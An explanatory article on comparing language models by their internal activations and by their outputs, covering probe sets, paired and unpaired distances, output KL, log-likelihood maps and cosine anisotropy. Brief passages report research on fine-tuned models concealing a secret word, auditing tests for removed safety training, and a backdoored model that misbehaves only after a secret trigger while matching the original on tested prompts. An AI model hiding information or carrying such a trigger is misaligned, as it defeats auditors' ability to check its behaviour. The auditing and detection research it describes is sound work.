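# Measuring behavioural similarity between language models from their internal activations

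## Activations, outputs and the two ways to compare models

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Researchers can compare two models by their outputs on the same inputs or by their activations, the vectors of numbers the models compute on the way to those outputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, calls closeness of outputs functional similarity and closeness of activations representational similarity. Behavioural similarity is a plainer name for functional similarity. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) mentions practical reasons to measure similarity, including choosing among released models, catching illegal reuse of a model and keeping model behaviour in line with human goals.

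Comparisons of activations usually produce a single number. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. Gaussian KL divergence fits a normal distribution to each model's activations and compares the fits. Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of activations must be moved to match the other, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities within and between the sets. It is hard to tell whether two models that are close on any of these measures also behave alike.

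### From a prompt to a next-token distribution

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". A tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary; here there is roughly one per word. The model looks up a vector for each token. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, that vector starts a running total at its position, the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two additions that every layer makes to it: an attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block transforms what has accumulated at the position itself. In the notation of Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*,

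$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$. That vector is an activation, or hidden state. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, so a five-token prompt produces 160 such vectors, or about 655,000 numbers, before the first word of an answer.

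After the last layer the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that turns it into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)).$$

If the vocabulary contains only "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", and their logits are 5, 3 and 2, their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, so only the final position's vector can depend on the whole prompt. The model computes the next-token probabilities from that vector at the last layer.

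To write an answer, the model samples a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. It therefore needs about 300 successive steps to write a 300-token answer, but it can process a fixed text of the same length in one forward pass, computing all positions together.

### Why infer behaviour from activations

The first advantage of comparing activations is that it takes less computation. Sampled answers vary, so judging behaviour from them takes many generations per prompt, whereas activations on a fixed prompt take one pass through the model. In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 45 models from three base models in five domains such as law, medicine and coding. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data. They ran five content-free instruction templates through each model and subtracted the base model's activation at the last token from the fine-tuned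 model's. The resulting vectors grouped the models by domain with an average silhouette score of 0.61, on a scale from −1 to 1. Embeddings of the text the models generated from the same templates scored 0.09.

That gap slightly overstates the advantage of activations over outputs. Differences in logits, which are already outputs, scored 0.51 on the same test, so most of the information missing from the generated text was still present in the probabilities before sampling. A medical question would presumably also have revealed the medical models fairly quickly.

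Activations may also show a disposition that the sampled outputs did not. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of one model to work with a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without disclosing it. They then used an activation oracle, a second language model that answers questions about the first's activations. An oracle trained only on the original model named the secret word 93% of the time when the fine-tuned copies were giving hints, and its accuracy stayed high when the copies produced controlled, uninformative text. Simple classifiers trained on the activations identified the word almost perfectly, but the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both their training and test data, so the classifiers may have identified the copy rather than the word.

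*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a similar result on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. An AI agent with access to activation differences on random web pages identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and identified specific details over 30 times better. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace from the activation differences, which suggests that very narrow training makes a model's activations unusually easy to interpret.

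Sometimes the extra information is about how the models behave on other inputs. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older language model. The copies had nearly identical scores on a standard test of inference between sentences, but some coped with a harder variant of the test and others failed badly. When Brown and colleagues joined the early layers of one copy to the late layers of another, accuracy on the standard test dropped only if one copy had coped with the harder variant and the other had failed, and the join was more than about three quarters of the way through the model.

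All of these cases involve inferring a difference in training or behaviour from a difference in activations. Inferring similarity is harder. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two models' outputs differ, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final output layer explains the gap, whereas models with similar outputs may have quite different activations. They also warn that a high similarity score need not mean that the models behave similarly, since a study normally examines one layer on a limited set of inputs, with a measure that ignores some differences by design. In their study of language models, Klabunde and colleagues are more hopeful about the last layer, because the models have little computation left in which to diverge.

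### Collecting an activation sample

Researchers run both models on a fixed collection of texts, called the probe set. At a chosen layer, they record each model's activation for each text, either at one chosen token or averaged over tokens. They stack each model's activations into a table, called the activation sample, with one row per text. Some studies instead keep every token as its own row. The texts, the layer and the treatment of tokens can each affect the measured similarity.

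Measured similarity depends heavily on the probe set. Klabunde and colleagues compared 11 models of about 7 billion parameters on commonsense sentences and again on coding prompts. The two rankings of model pairs by similarity correlated at only 0.34 on average, and GPT-J, which looked typical on the sentences, stood out as dissimilar on the code. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found a similar dependence among 16 models by correlating one model's pairwise distances between sentences with another's. Agreement was 0.48 across varied sentences and 0.33 among sentences that shared a grammatical form. On web text, restricting the comparison to each sentence's nearest neighbours lowered agreement from about 0.53 to 0.10.

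Studies differ in which layer's activations they use. Xu and colleagues used the last layer, Wu and Khosla used the second-to-last, and the study of narrow fine-tuning used the middle layer.

Researchers usually take the activation at the final token, which can reflect the whole prompt, or the mean over all tokens. The choice can change the results considerably. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), a score for how well clusters of activations matched emotion labels was 0.171 with the final token and 0.045 with the mean. The mean is useful for comparing prompts in different languages, as in *LinguaMap* (2026), because the same sentence splits into different numbers of tokens and there is no natural token-by-token match.

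According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), a few coordinates in trained transformers reach thousands of times the median size, mostly at the first token or at delimiters. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produce such extreme values when they come first. A coordinate 2,000 times its normal size at one position still adds 100 times the normal size to an average over 20 tokens, so an average that includes the first position may reflect little else. Chat formats can also fill the early positions with fixed text. In Qwen2.5, the first eleven positions hold the same system prompt, so a sample from them contains none of the user's text (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

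The remaining choice is whether both models process the same fixed text or each processes its own generations. Fixed text gives both models the same input and allows a direct check against behaviour. *SimMerge* (2026), for instance, uses one probe set to compute both the cosine similarity of activations and the output KL (the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over inputs). KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Having each model process its own generations is closer to how people use the models. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) distinguishes testing a model on fixed completions from testing it on what it would write itself.

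But own generations mix two things. Write $\bar h_A(x_A)$ for model A's average activation on its own text and $\bar h_B(x_B)$ for model B's on its own. Then

$$\bar h_A(x_A) - \bar h_B(x_B) = [\bar h_A(x_A) - \bar h_B(x_A)] + [\bar h_B(x_A) - \bar h_B(x_B)].$$

The bracket with two models and one text measures how differently the models process the same text. The other bracket, with one model and two texts, measures the difference in what the models wrote, which could be large even if they process any text almost identically. Running B on A's text is enough to separate these two differences.

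A control experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, suggests how large the effect of text can be. They grouped activations by properties such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, then averaged each group. The averages for a base model on web text and a chat model on its own answers lay in nearly unrelated directions. When they kept the chat model and the chat format fixed and replaced only its answers with another model's, the averages were almost as unrelated as before. This result covers only these averages, and whole activations may change less.

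Fixed text can also bias the comparison. In the same study, each of five chat models predicted its own text more confidently than text by any of the others, though the effect nearly disappeared in models of around 2 billion parameters. A probe set written by one of the two models being compared therefore favours that model, so text from a third source seems the safer default.

### Paired and unpaired comparison

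With two activation samples in hand, one can match them row by row or compare them as wholes. A paired comparison sets the two vectors for the same input side by side. An unpaired comparison ignores which input produced which vector. Suppose activations have only two coordinates:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Two plus two is | (3, 1) | (3, 4) | 3 |
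| The opposite of hot is | (3, 4) | (0, 1) | 4.24 |

The paired distance averages 3.41, but the unpaired distance is zero because both models produced the same set of three points. If these are last-layer activations and the models share an unembedding, then B completes "The capital of France is" exactly as A completes "Two plus two is". B is wrong on every prompt, and no unpaired measure can detect this.

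Cosine similarity is normally a paired measure. *LongReD* (2025) averages it over all positions to measure how far a model's activations have moved after training on longer texts. Gaussian KL, Wasserstein distance and MMD are normally unpaired. *Hopscotch* (2025) uses MMD to measure how far activations shift after some attention blocks are removed. Unpaired measures allow samples that differ in size and come from different texts, so they still apply when each model processes its own generations. But they need a null baseline, the distance measured when there is no real difference, because even two random halves of one model's sample will rarely match exactly.

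The simplest unpaired summaries are the mean vector and the covariance matrix. The mean vector averages each coordinate: for model A it is (2, 2). The covariance matrix describes the spread around it. A's three points deviate from the mean by (−2, −1), (1, −1) and (1, 2). The average squared deviation, or variance, is 2 in each coordinate, and the average product of the two deviations, the covariance, is (2 − 1 + 2)/3 = 1:

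$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The positive covariance means the coordinates tend to rise together. A model with activations (0, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 0) would have the same mean and variances but a covariance of −1, so comparing means alone would not reveal the difference.

Some measures appear to be paired but depend only on mean activations. Xu and colleagues subtract activations prompt by prompt and then average the differences, which gives the same result as subtracting one mean from the other. In the table, the differences are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, −3), which average to zero even though every prompt shows a difference. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks drift from a base model using the distance between mean activations, which would also be zero in this example.

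### Three situations

What a distance can mean depends on where the two samples came from.

Comparing one model under two prompts keeps the weights, coordinates and unembedding the same and changes only the input. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to play each of 275 characters, collected 1,200 responses per character and averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens. The model wrote these responses itself, so distances between characters include differences in the text. For one model, they also ran the chat version's responses through its base model, which holds the text fixed, and found that the main directions of variation were nearly identical.

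A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights and largely keeps the base model's coordinates, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's makes sense. The two models also tend to behave fairly similarly. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), the median KL divergence between the probabilities two models give to text was 0.40 bits per byte for 66 such pairs, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of the same model type.

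For pairs of different types, the median was 2.2 bits per byte. Two independently trained models may differ in tokenizer and in number of coordinates. Even when the number of coordinates matches, coordinate 17 in one model has no particular relation to coordinate 17 in the other, so a raw cosine or Wasserstein distance between the models means little until the two spaces are aligned.

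## What counts as behaving alike: comparisons of outputs

Researchers need a measure of behaviour that does not use activations to test whether close activations mean similar behaviour. The natural standard is the models' outputs on the same inputs. An activation measure passes if the pairs of models it places close together also have close outputs. Some comparisons of outputs use the probabilities that two models give to the same text, and others use the answers that the models write.

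### Next-token probabilities on shared text

Output KL compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every position of a text that both have read. For models A and B and a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{Output KL}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v}p_A(v\mid y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_A(v\mid y_{<t})}{p_B(v\mid y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$ and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Researchers then average over the probe set. At a single position with a vocabulary of three tokens, the sum might look like this:

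| Token | Model A | Model B | A's probability × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.230 |
| Lyon | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.104 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.035 |

The last column adds up to about 0.09 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.13 bits. Both models would still answer "Paris" if they always chose the most likely token, so output KL can reflect a difference that does not appear in the text. Output KL also depends on direction. From B to A it is 0.10 nats, which is nearly the same, but the two directions can differ much more. Suppose model C gives "Paris" the same probability as A does, but gives "the" only 0.0001 and "Lyon" the rest. The divergence is 0.27 nats from A to C but only 0.06 from C to A, because A produces "the" one time in twenty and C almost never does.

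The sum over $v$ requires a shared vocabulary. If A has a token for "Paris" and B represents the word as "Par" and "is", B has no single token probability to compare with A's 0.80. The two models also split the text at different points, so their token positions do not match. Output KL is therefore better for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, or one model under two prompts, than for comparing models from different developers.

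Where it applies, output KL uses the whole distribution, needs no sampling and does not rely on another model to interpret the text. But it ignores meaning. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which recommend the same treatment but may have different probabilities. Averaging over tokens can also hide a real difference in meaning. Suppose model A answers yes to a question with probability 0.9, model B answers no with probability 0.9, and they give identical probabilities for the other 299 tokens of the answer. The divergence at the yes-or-no token is 1.76 nats, but the average is 0.006, far below the 0.09 in the example about Paris.

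### Log-likelihood vectors

One way to compare models with different vocabularies is to use the probabilities they assign to whole texts. Any language model can score any text by multiplying the probabilities of the text's tokens, however it splits the text into tokens. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) uses these scores as coordinates to place every model in the same space.

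The method starts with $N$ fixed texts. For each model $i$ and text $x$, it adds up the log probabilities of the tokens to get the log-likelihood $\ell_i(x)$. It then centres the scores by subtracting the model's mean over all the texts, which leaves $\xi_i(x)$. The squared Euclidean distance between two models' centred scores gives an estimate of the KL divergence between them:

$$\text{KL}(p_i,p_j)\approx\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\big(\xi_i(x_s)-\xi_j(x_s)\big)^2.$$

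Suppose model A scores three texts at −100, −120 and −140, and model B scores them at −104, −118 and −144. Their means are −120 and −122, so the centred scores are (20, 0, −20) and (18, 4, −22). The differences are 2, −4 and 2, and their squares add up to 24. Dividing by $2N = 6$ gives 4 nats per text, or roughly 0.006 bits per byte for texts of about 970 bytes.

KL divergence is the average difference in log-likelihood between two models, and when the differences are small it is about half their variance. Each model's probabilities must sum to one over all possible texts, so one model cannot give every text a lower probability than another model does. Let $d(x)=\ell_i(x)-\ell_j(x)$. Because $p_j$ sums to one, the average of $e^{-d}$ over texts drawn from model $i$ is exactly 1. For small $d$, $e^{-d}\approx 1-d+d^2/2$, so the average of $d$ is about half the average of $d^2$. The first average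 is the KL divergence, and the second is the variance of $d$ up to smaller terms. The method replaces texts drawn from the model with texts from a fixed corpus, so it works best when both models fit that corpus well.

The study scored 1,018 models on 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text. Scoring a 7-billion-parameter model took about ten minutes on one GPU, and adding a model does not require rerunning the others. The nearest neighbours of Llama 3 8B were mostly its own derivatives, from a re-upload at 0.000 bits per byte to a more heavily retrained version at 0.33. But a model's nearest neighbours can also behave very differently from it. The ten nearest neighbours of CodeGemma 2B, a model for writing code, were all code models, but the closest was 2.46 bits per byte away, more than seven times as far as the tenth neighbour of Llama 3 8B.

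The study tested the estimate on Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which share a tokenizer. It computed the KL divergence exactly at every token and compared the total for each text with a token-level version of the squared distance. The correlation across texts was 0.893. A larger check covered every pair among 287 models and found a correlation of 0.904, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence between two models over all possible texts, so the study used a proxy that was also built from log-likelihoods. The second correlation therefore mainly confirms that two related estimates agree.

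The coordinates carry information about what models can do. A linear regression on them predicted average scores on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.976, although having closely related models across the training and test sets probably made the task easier.

Most people use language models to answer prompts, and a score for free-standing text is weak evidence of how they do so. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) therefore scored each fixed response given its prompt, $\log p(y\mid x)$, and left the rest of the method unchanged. The squared distance then estimates the KL divergence between two models' response distributions, averaged over prompts. On their map of 552 models, families such as Qwen, Mistral and Llama formed coherent regions, and neighbouring models tended to have similar benchmark scores.

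The same space can represent one model under several prompts. When Oyama and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to every prompt, or repeated the prompt, the models' positions shifted in consistent directions. Making both changes shifted them by roughly the sum of the separate shifts. But the responses are still fixed in advance, so the distance may be based on text that neither model would ever write.

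### Comparing the answers models write

The alternative is to compare the models' answers. Researchers usually pass the answers through an embedding model, a separate network that maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. This works for closed models, whose activations and probabilities are unavailable.

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, applied it to 32 models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Each model answered the same 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks. From the embedded answers they computed three distances:

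- The mean per-prompt distance is the Euclidean distance between two models' answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.
- The PCA-compressed distance starts from the same per-prompt distances but reduces each pair's 10,000 numbers to one score, along the direction in which pairs of models vary most. Prompts on which some pairs agree and others disagree count for more.
- The Gromov–Wasserstein distance drops the pairing by prompt. It takes the dissimilarities among one model's own answers and looks for the matching with another model's answers that best preserves them. As with other unpaired measures, two models could score zero here while answering every prompt differently.

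Across the 496 pairs of models, the PCA-compressed distance ranked pairs much as the mean distance did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the mean distance. The choice of distance matters more for finding the model most similar to a given one. The nearest neighbour came from the same family for 21 of the 32 models by the mean distance, 17 by the PCA-compressed distance and 14 by Gromov–Wasserstein.

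The broad picture changed little with the choice of embedding model or distance. Three other embedding models, one of them 73 times smaller, gave rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original. An MMD between the token embeddings of the two answers to each prompt gave a correlation of 0.98. GPT-2, by far the oldest model, was an outlier under every distance. It remains unclear whether the same structure would appear on requests unlike benchmark questions.

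Qiao and colleagues also collected only one answer per model and prompt, so each distance includes some sampling noise. Averaging over 10,000 prompts reduces the effect of this noise on the ranking, but on a single prompt, two answers from the same model may differ as much as answers from two models. Rauba and colleagues therefore compare sets of answers, for example 20 from each model. They compute the similarity of every pair within one set and of every pair across the two sets. If the models answer alike, the within-set and cross-set similarities should have the same distribution.

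To judge the gap between those distributions, they shuffle the 40 answers, split them into two new sets and compute the gap again. Repeating this many times gives a null baseline. If only 1% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. If the real gap is typical of the shuffled ones, they can conclude only that they found no shift with the chosen similarity score, and the full distributions of text may still differ.

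Interpreting similarity scores also requires a null baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used embeddings to argue that different models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended requests, and treated similarities above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. That threshold looks very high next to the median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline of answer pairs that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of a high similarity score therefore comes from answering the same question, but some convergence remains, because the same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the baseline pairs.

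Researchers can also ask people or another model to judge the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Hatzel (2026) used human readers and three automatic methods to judge narrative similarity, and found that stories by ten language models resembled each other more than stories by people did. Researchers can also train a classifier to recognise which model wrote a text, and count the models as more alike the more often it fails to tell them apart.

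When questions have right answers, agreement on mistakes is more informative than overall agreement, because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

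### Testing for a shift in one behaviour

Often the question is only whether one behaviour has changed. A company that fine-tunes a model for translation may not mind if its style changes, but it will want to know if the model has become more toxic. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) designed a test for this case in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The test needs a scoring function, such as an automatic toxicity scorer, that rates each answer between 0 and 1 for that behaviour.

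The test works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each new prompt, both models answer and the scoring function gives $b$ for the old model's answer and $b'$ for the new one's. The wealth is then multiplied by

$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

where $\phi$ is a small neural network that has learned from earlier prompts which scores are typical of which model, and $\epsilon$ is the amount of change that the auditor will tolerate. If the scores have not shifted by more than $\epsilon$, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as it gets there. With no tolerance, and with $\phi(b)=0.3$ and $\phi(b')=-0.1$ each time, each prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and nine prompts are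 enough. Real scores are much noisier.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three chat models by fine-tuning and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When both sets of answers came from the same unmodified model, it wrongly reported a difference less than 5% of the time.

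The test is efficient because it reduces each answer to one number, but that number omits most of what the answer contains. A model could pass the toxicity test even if it had lost the ability to do arithmetic. Like any unpaired comparison, the test also compares only the overall distributions of scores, so a new model could pass if it was toxic just as often but towards different people.

### Why outputs give no single ground truth

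The choice of standard for activations matters because these measures do not all rank pairs of models in the same order. Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures covering several aspects of language. The models tended to express the same overall meaning but differed in vocabulary, structure and conventions such as how they open and close an answer.

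They also asked eight people to judge 90 pairs of texts. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.417 with the judgements of similarity in meaning and at only 0.140 with the judgements of form. A method that matches the texts sentence by sentence reached 0.606 for meaning. Embedding distance is therefore a moderate guide to whether two models' outputs are similar in meaning and a poor guide to whether they are similar in form.

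This bears on whether models are becoming more alike, a question on which two of the studies seem to conflict. Qiao and colleagues found that distances between families fell with release date, which suggests that models are converging. Hu and colleagues found that 21 measures of difference between models changed significantly from 2024 to 2026, and that 14 of these increased. Neither trend is secure, since the newer models also differ from the older ones in size and design. But both could be right if models' answers are becoming more similar in meaning and more distinct in wording. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a much smaller comparison, is consistent with the part about meaning. It found that models explaining statistics problems shared a common set of concepts, and that their wording was only slightly more alike within a developer than between developers (0.509 against 0.481 on a score for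 shared vocabulary).

Measures based on probabilities can disagree with each other too. Oyama and colleagues scored two versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, on prompts and responses from the Tulu 3 dataset. The earlier version had learned from example answers, and the later one had then received further training on preferences between answers. The average log-likelihood of the responses fell from −125.7 in the earlier version to −149.7 in the later one, so by that measure the earlier version fits the dataset better. But when they measured how much the prompt helps by subtracting the log-likelihood of the response on its own, $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y)$, the average rose from 97.3 to 99.6, which puts the later version slightly ahead. This happened because the further training made the responses less likely both with and without the prompt, but slightly more so without it.

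An activation measure can therefore agree with behaviour by one standard and disagree with it by another. Output KL is the best default for models that share a vocabulary, because it discards the least information about the next token. Comparing the meaning of outputs, or scores for one behaviour, is noisier but more relevant to what users will notice.

### Dependence on prompts and rare behaviour

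All of these comparisons describe the models only on the inputs used. Small changes in wording may not matter much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same prompt, and 0.781 between answers to a prompt and answers to its paraphrases. Changing the kind of text matters more. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* notes that different texts would produce a different map, and that adding code would separate the code models more finely.

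Earlier turns of a conversation can matter even more than the topic. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one model take over a conversation that another had begun, as a dishonest reseller might do to save money. The substitute picked up the style of the earlier turns. When DeepSeek took over from Claude Sonnet, a classifier's detection rate dropped from 0.97 to 0.72. Earlier turns also caused false alarms. When Tian compared replies from long conversations with replies from fresh ones, a standard test based on MMD rejected all nine models, though none had been replaced. Comparing the reply with the genuine model's samples from the same conversation reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.056 and still caught 81% of substituted sessions after four turns.

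Rare differences in behaviour are harder to detect. If two models differ on one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 300 prompts will miss the difference 97% of the time, and a set of 10,000 will still miss it 37% of the time. Even if the set includes such a prompt, averaging can hide the difference. A divergence of 5 nats on that prompt adds only 0.0005 nats to the mean over 10,000 prompts. Targeted prompts help when researchers know what they are looking for, but a model trained to misbehave only after a secret phrase could match the original model on every prompt they try.

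## Cosine similarity

To compute the cosine similarity of two vectors, multiply them coordinate by coordinate, add up the products and divide by both lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors have the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For (3, 1) and (3, 4), the products of matching entries add up to 13 and the lengths are 3.16 and 5, so the cosine is 13 / (3.16 × 5) = 0.82.

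A cosine similarity near 1 can make two vectors seem closer than they are. Two vectors of equal length are still 14% of that length apart at a cosine of 0.99, and 28% apart at 0.96.

### Three quantities with the same name

The cosine similarity of two models reported in a study may be any of three quantities. Here, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the models' activations on input $i$, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their mean activations, and $\bar o$ is the mean activation of their common base model.

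| Quantity | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average paired cosine | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos(a_i,b_i)$ | Do the models' activations on the same input point the same way? |
| Cosine between means | $\cos(\bar a,\bar b)$ | Do the models' average activations point the same way? |
| Cosine between changes | $\cos(\bar a-\bar o,\,\bar b-\bar o)$ | Did training move the two models away from the base in the same direction? |

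The average paired cosine, the cosine between means and the cosine between changes can have very different values. In the earlier example with three prompts, model B had the same activations as model A but on different prompts, so the average paired cosine is 0.65 while the cosine between means is 1. If a base model has mean activation (10, 10) and two fine-tuned models have means (10, 11) and (10, 9), the cosine between the fine-tuned means is 0.995, but the cosine between their changes from the base model is −1.

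Cosine similarity compares two vectors, so using it to compare distributions requires averaging, and the average does not behave like a distance between distributions. If we ignore the pairing and average the cosine over every combination of a vector from A and a vector from B, the result depends only on the mean of each sample's vectors after scaling them to unit length. On this measure, model A's three activations have a similarity of 0.76 with themselves, but they would have a higher similarity, 0.87, with a sample whose vectors all pointed in A's average direction.

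### What cosine ignores

Cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths. If model B's activations were exactly twice model A's, every paired cosine would be 1. This matters little at the last layer, because the model normalises the vector before the unembedding and so discards most of the length. It matters more in the middle of the model, because later layers add their results to the vector, and the same addition turns a longer vector less. For example, adding (0, 10) to (10, 0) turns it by 45 degrees, but adding it to (20, 0) turns it by only about 27 degrees.

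The cosine between means also ignores spread. A model whose activation is always (2, 2) has the same mean as one that alternates between (0, 4) and (4, 0), so the cosine between their means is 1. Their average paired cosine is lower, at 0.71, but averaging can still hide a large difference on a few inputs.

### Why raw values run high

Activations in language models tend to occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading in all directions, a property known as anisotropy. Ethayarajh described it in 2019 in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, and it persists in newer models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of activations in 21 models. The average ranged from 0.86 in the smallest BLOOM model to 0.99 in several others, including Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B,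 at the layers they examined. Anisotropy does not seem to harm the models, since the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families were the most anisotropic and also the best at transferring a skill learned in English to other languages.

One cause is a large component that all activations share. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared vector $m$ and an individual part $r$ that differs from input to input. Then for two unrelated inputs

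$$\cos \approx \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+\lVert r\rVert^2},$$

so a random-pair cosine of 0.99 means that the shared part is about ten times as long as the individual part. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also measures the shared part more directly, by dividing the length of the mean activation by the mean length of the activations.

The random-pair cosine is a natural null baseline. If it is $b$, and two models with the same shared component have an average paired cosine of $c$, the cosine between the individual parts is roughly $(c-b)/(1-b)$. For example, with a baseline of 0.99, a paired cosine of 0.995 corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.5 between the individual parts.

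The other cause is that a few coordinates have very large values. For example, the activations (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999. Without the first coordinate, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0.

In GPT-2, an extreme real case, a single coordinate holds 41% of the variance in activations, and pairs of random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996 (Parupudi, 2026, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the largest values in current models to one layer, where certain tokens' activations grow several hundredfold. The residual stream then carries these values through the later layers. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single channel in the input to a feed-forward block controls whether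 this growth happens.

These large values may be hard to prevent through model design. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* reports an attempt to make them unnecessary by giving small models a separate, protected channel for their answers, but the same kind of outlier developed inside the new channel.

Extreme anisotropy can also hide similarity. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared twelve models by correlating their cosines between emotions. The base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with the others, including its own instruction-tuned version. The study attributes the low correlations to anisotropy, since rounding errors and tokenizer quirks can account for most of the differences between cosines when nearly all of them are almost identical.

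### Centring, standardising and removing dimensions

Centring means subtracting a mean activation from every vector before taking the cosine. It removes whatever is constant across inputs, including a coordinate that is always large. If the mean over the probe set is (100, 0, 0), then (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their cosine falls from 0.9999 to 0. The effect on real data can also be large. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), centring reduced the cosine between successive mean vectors from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39.

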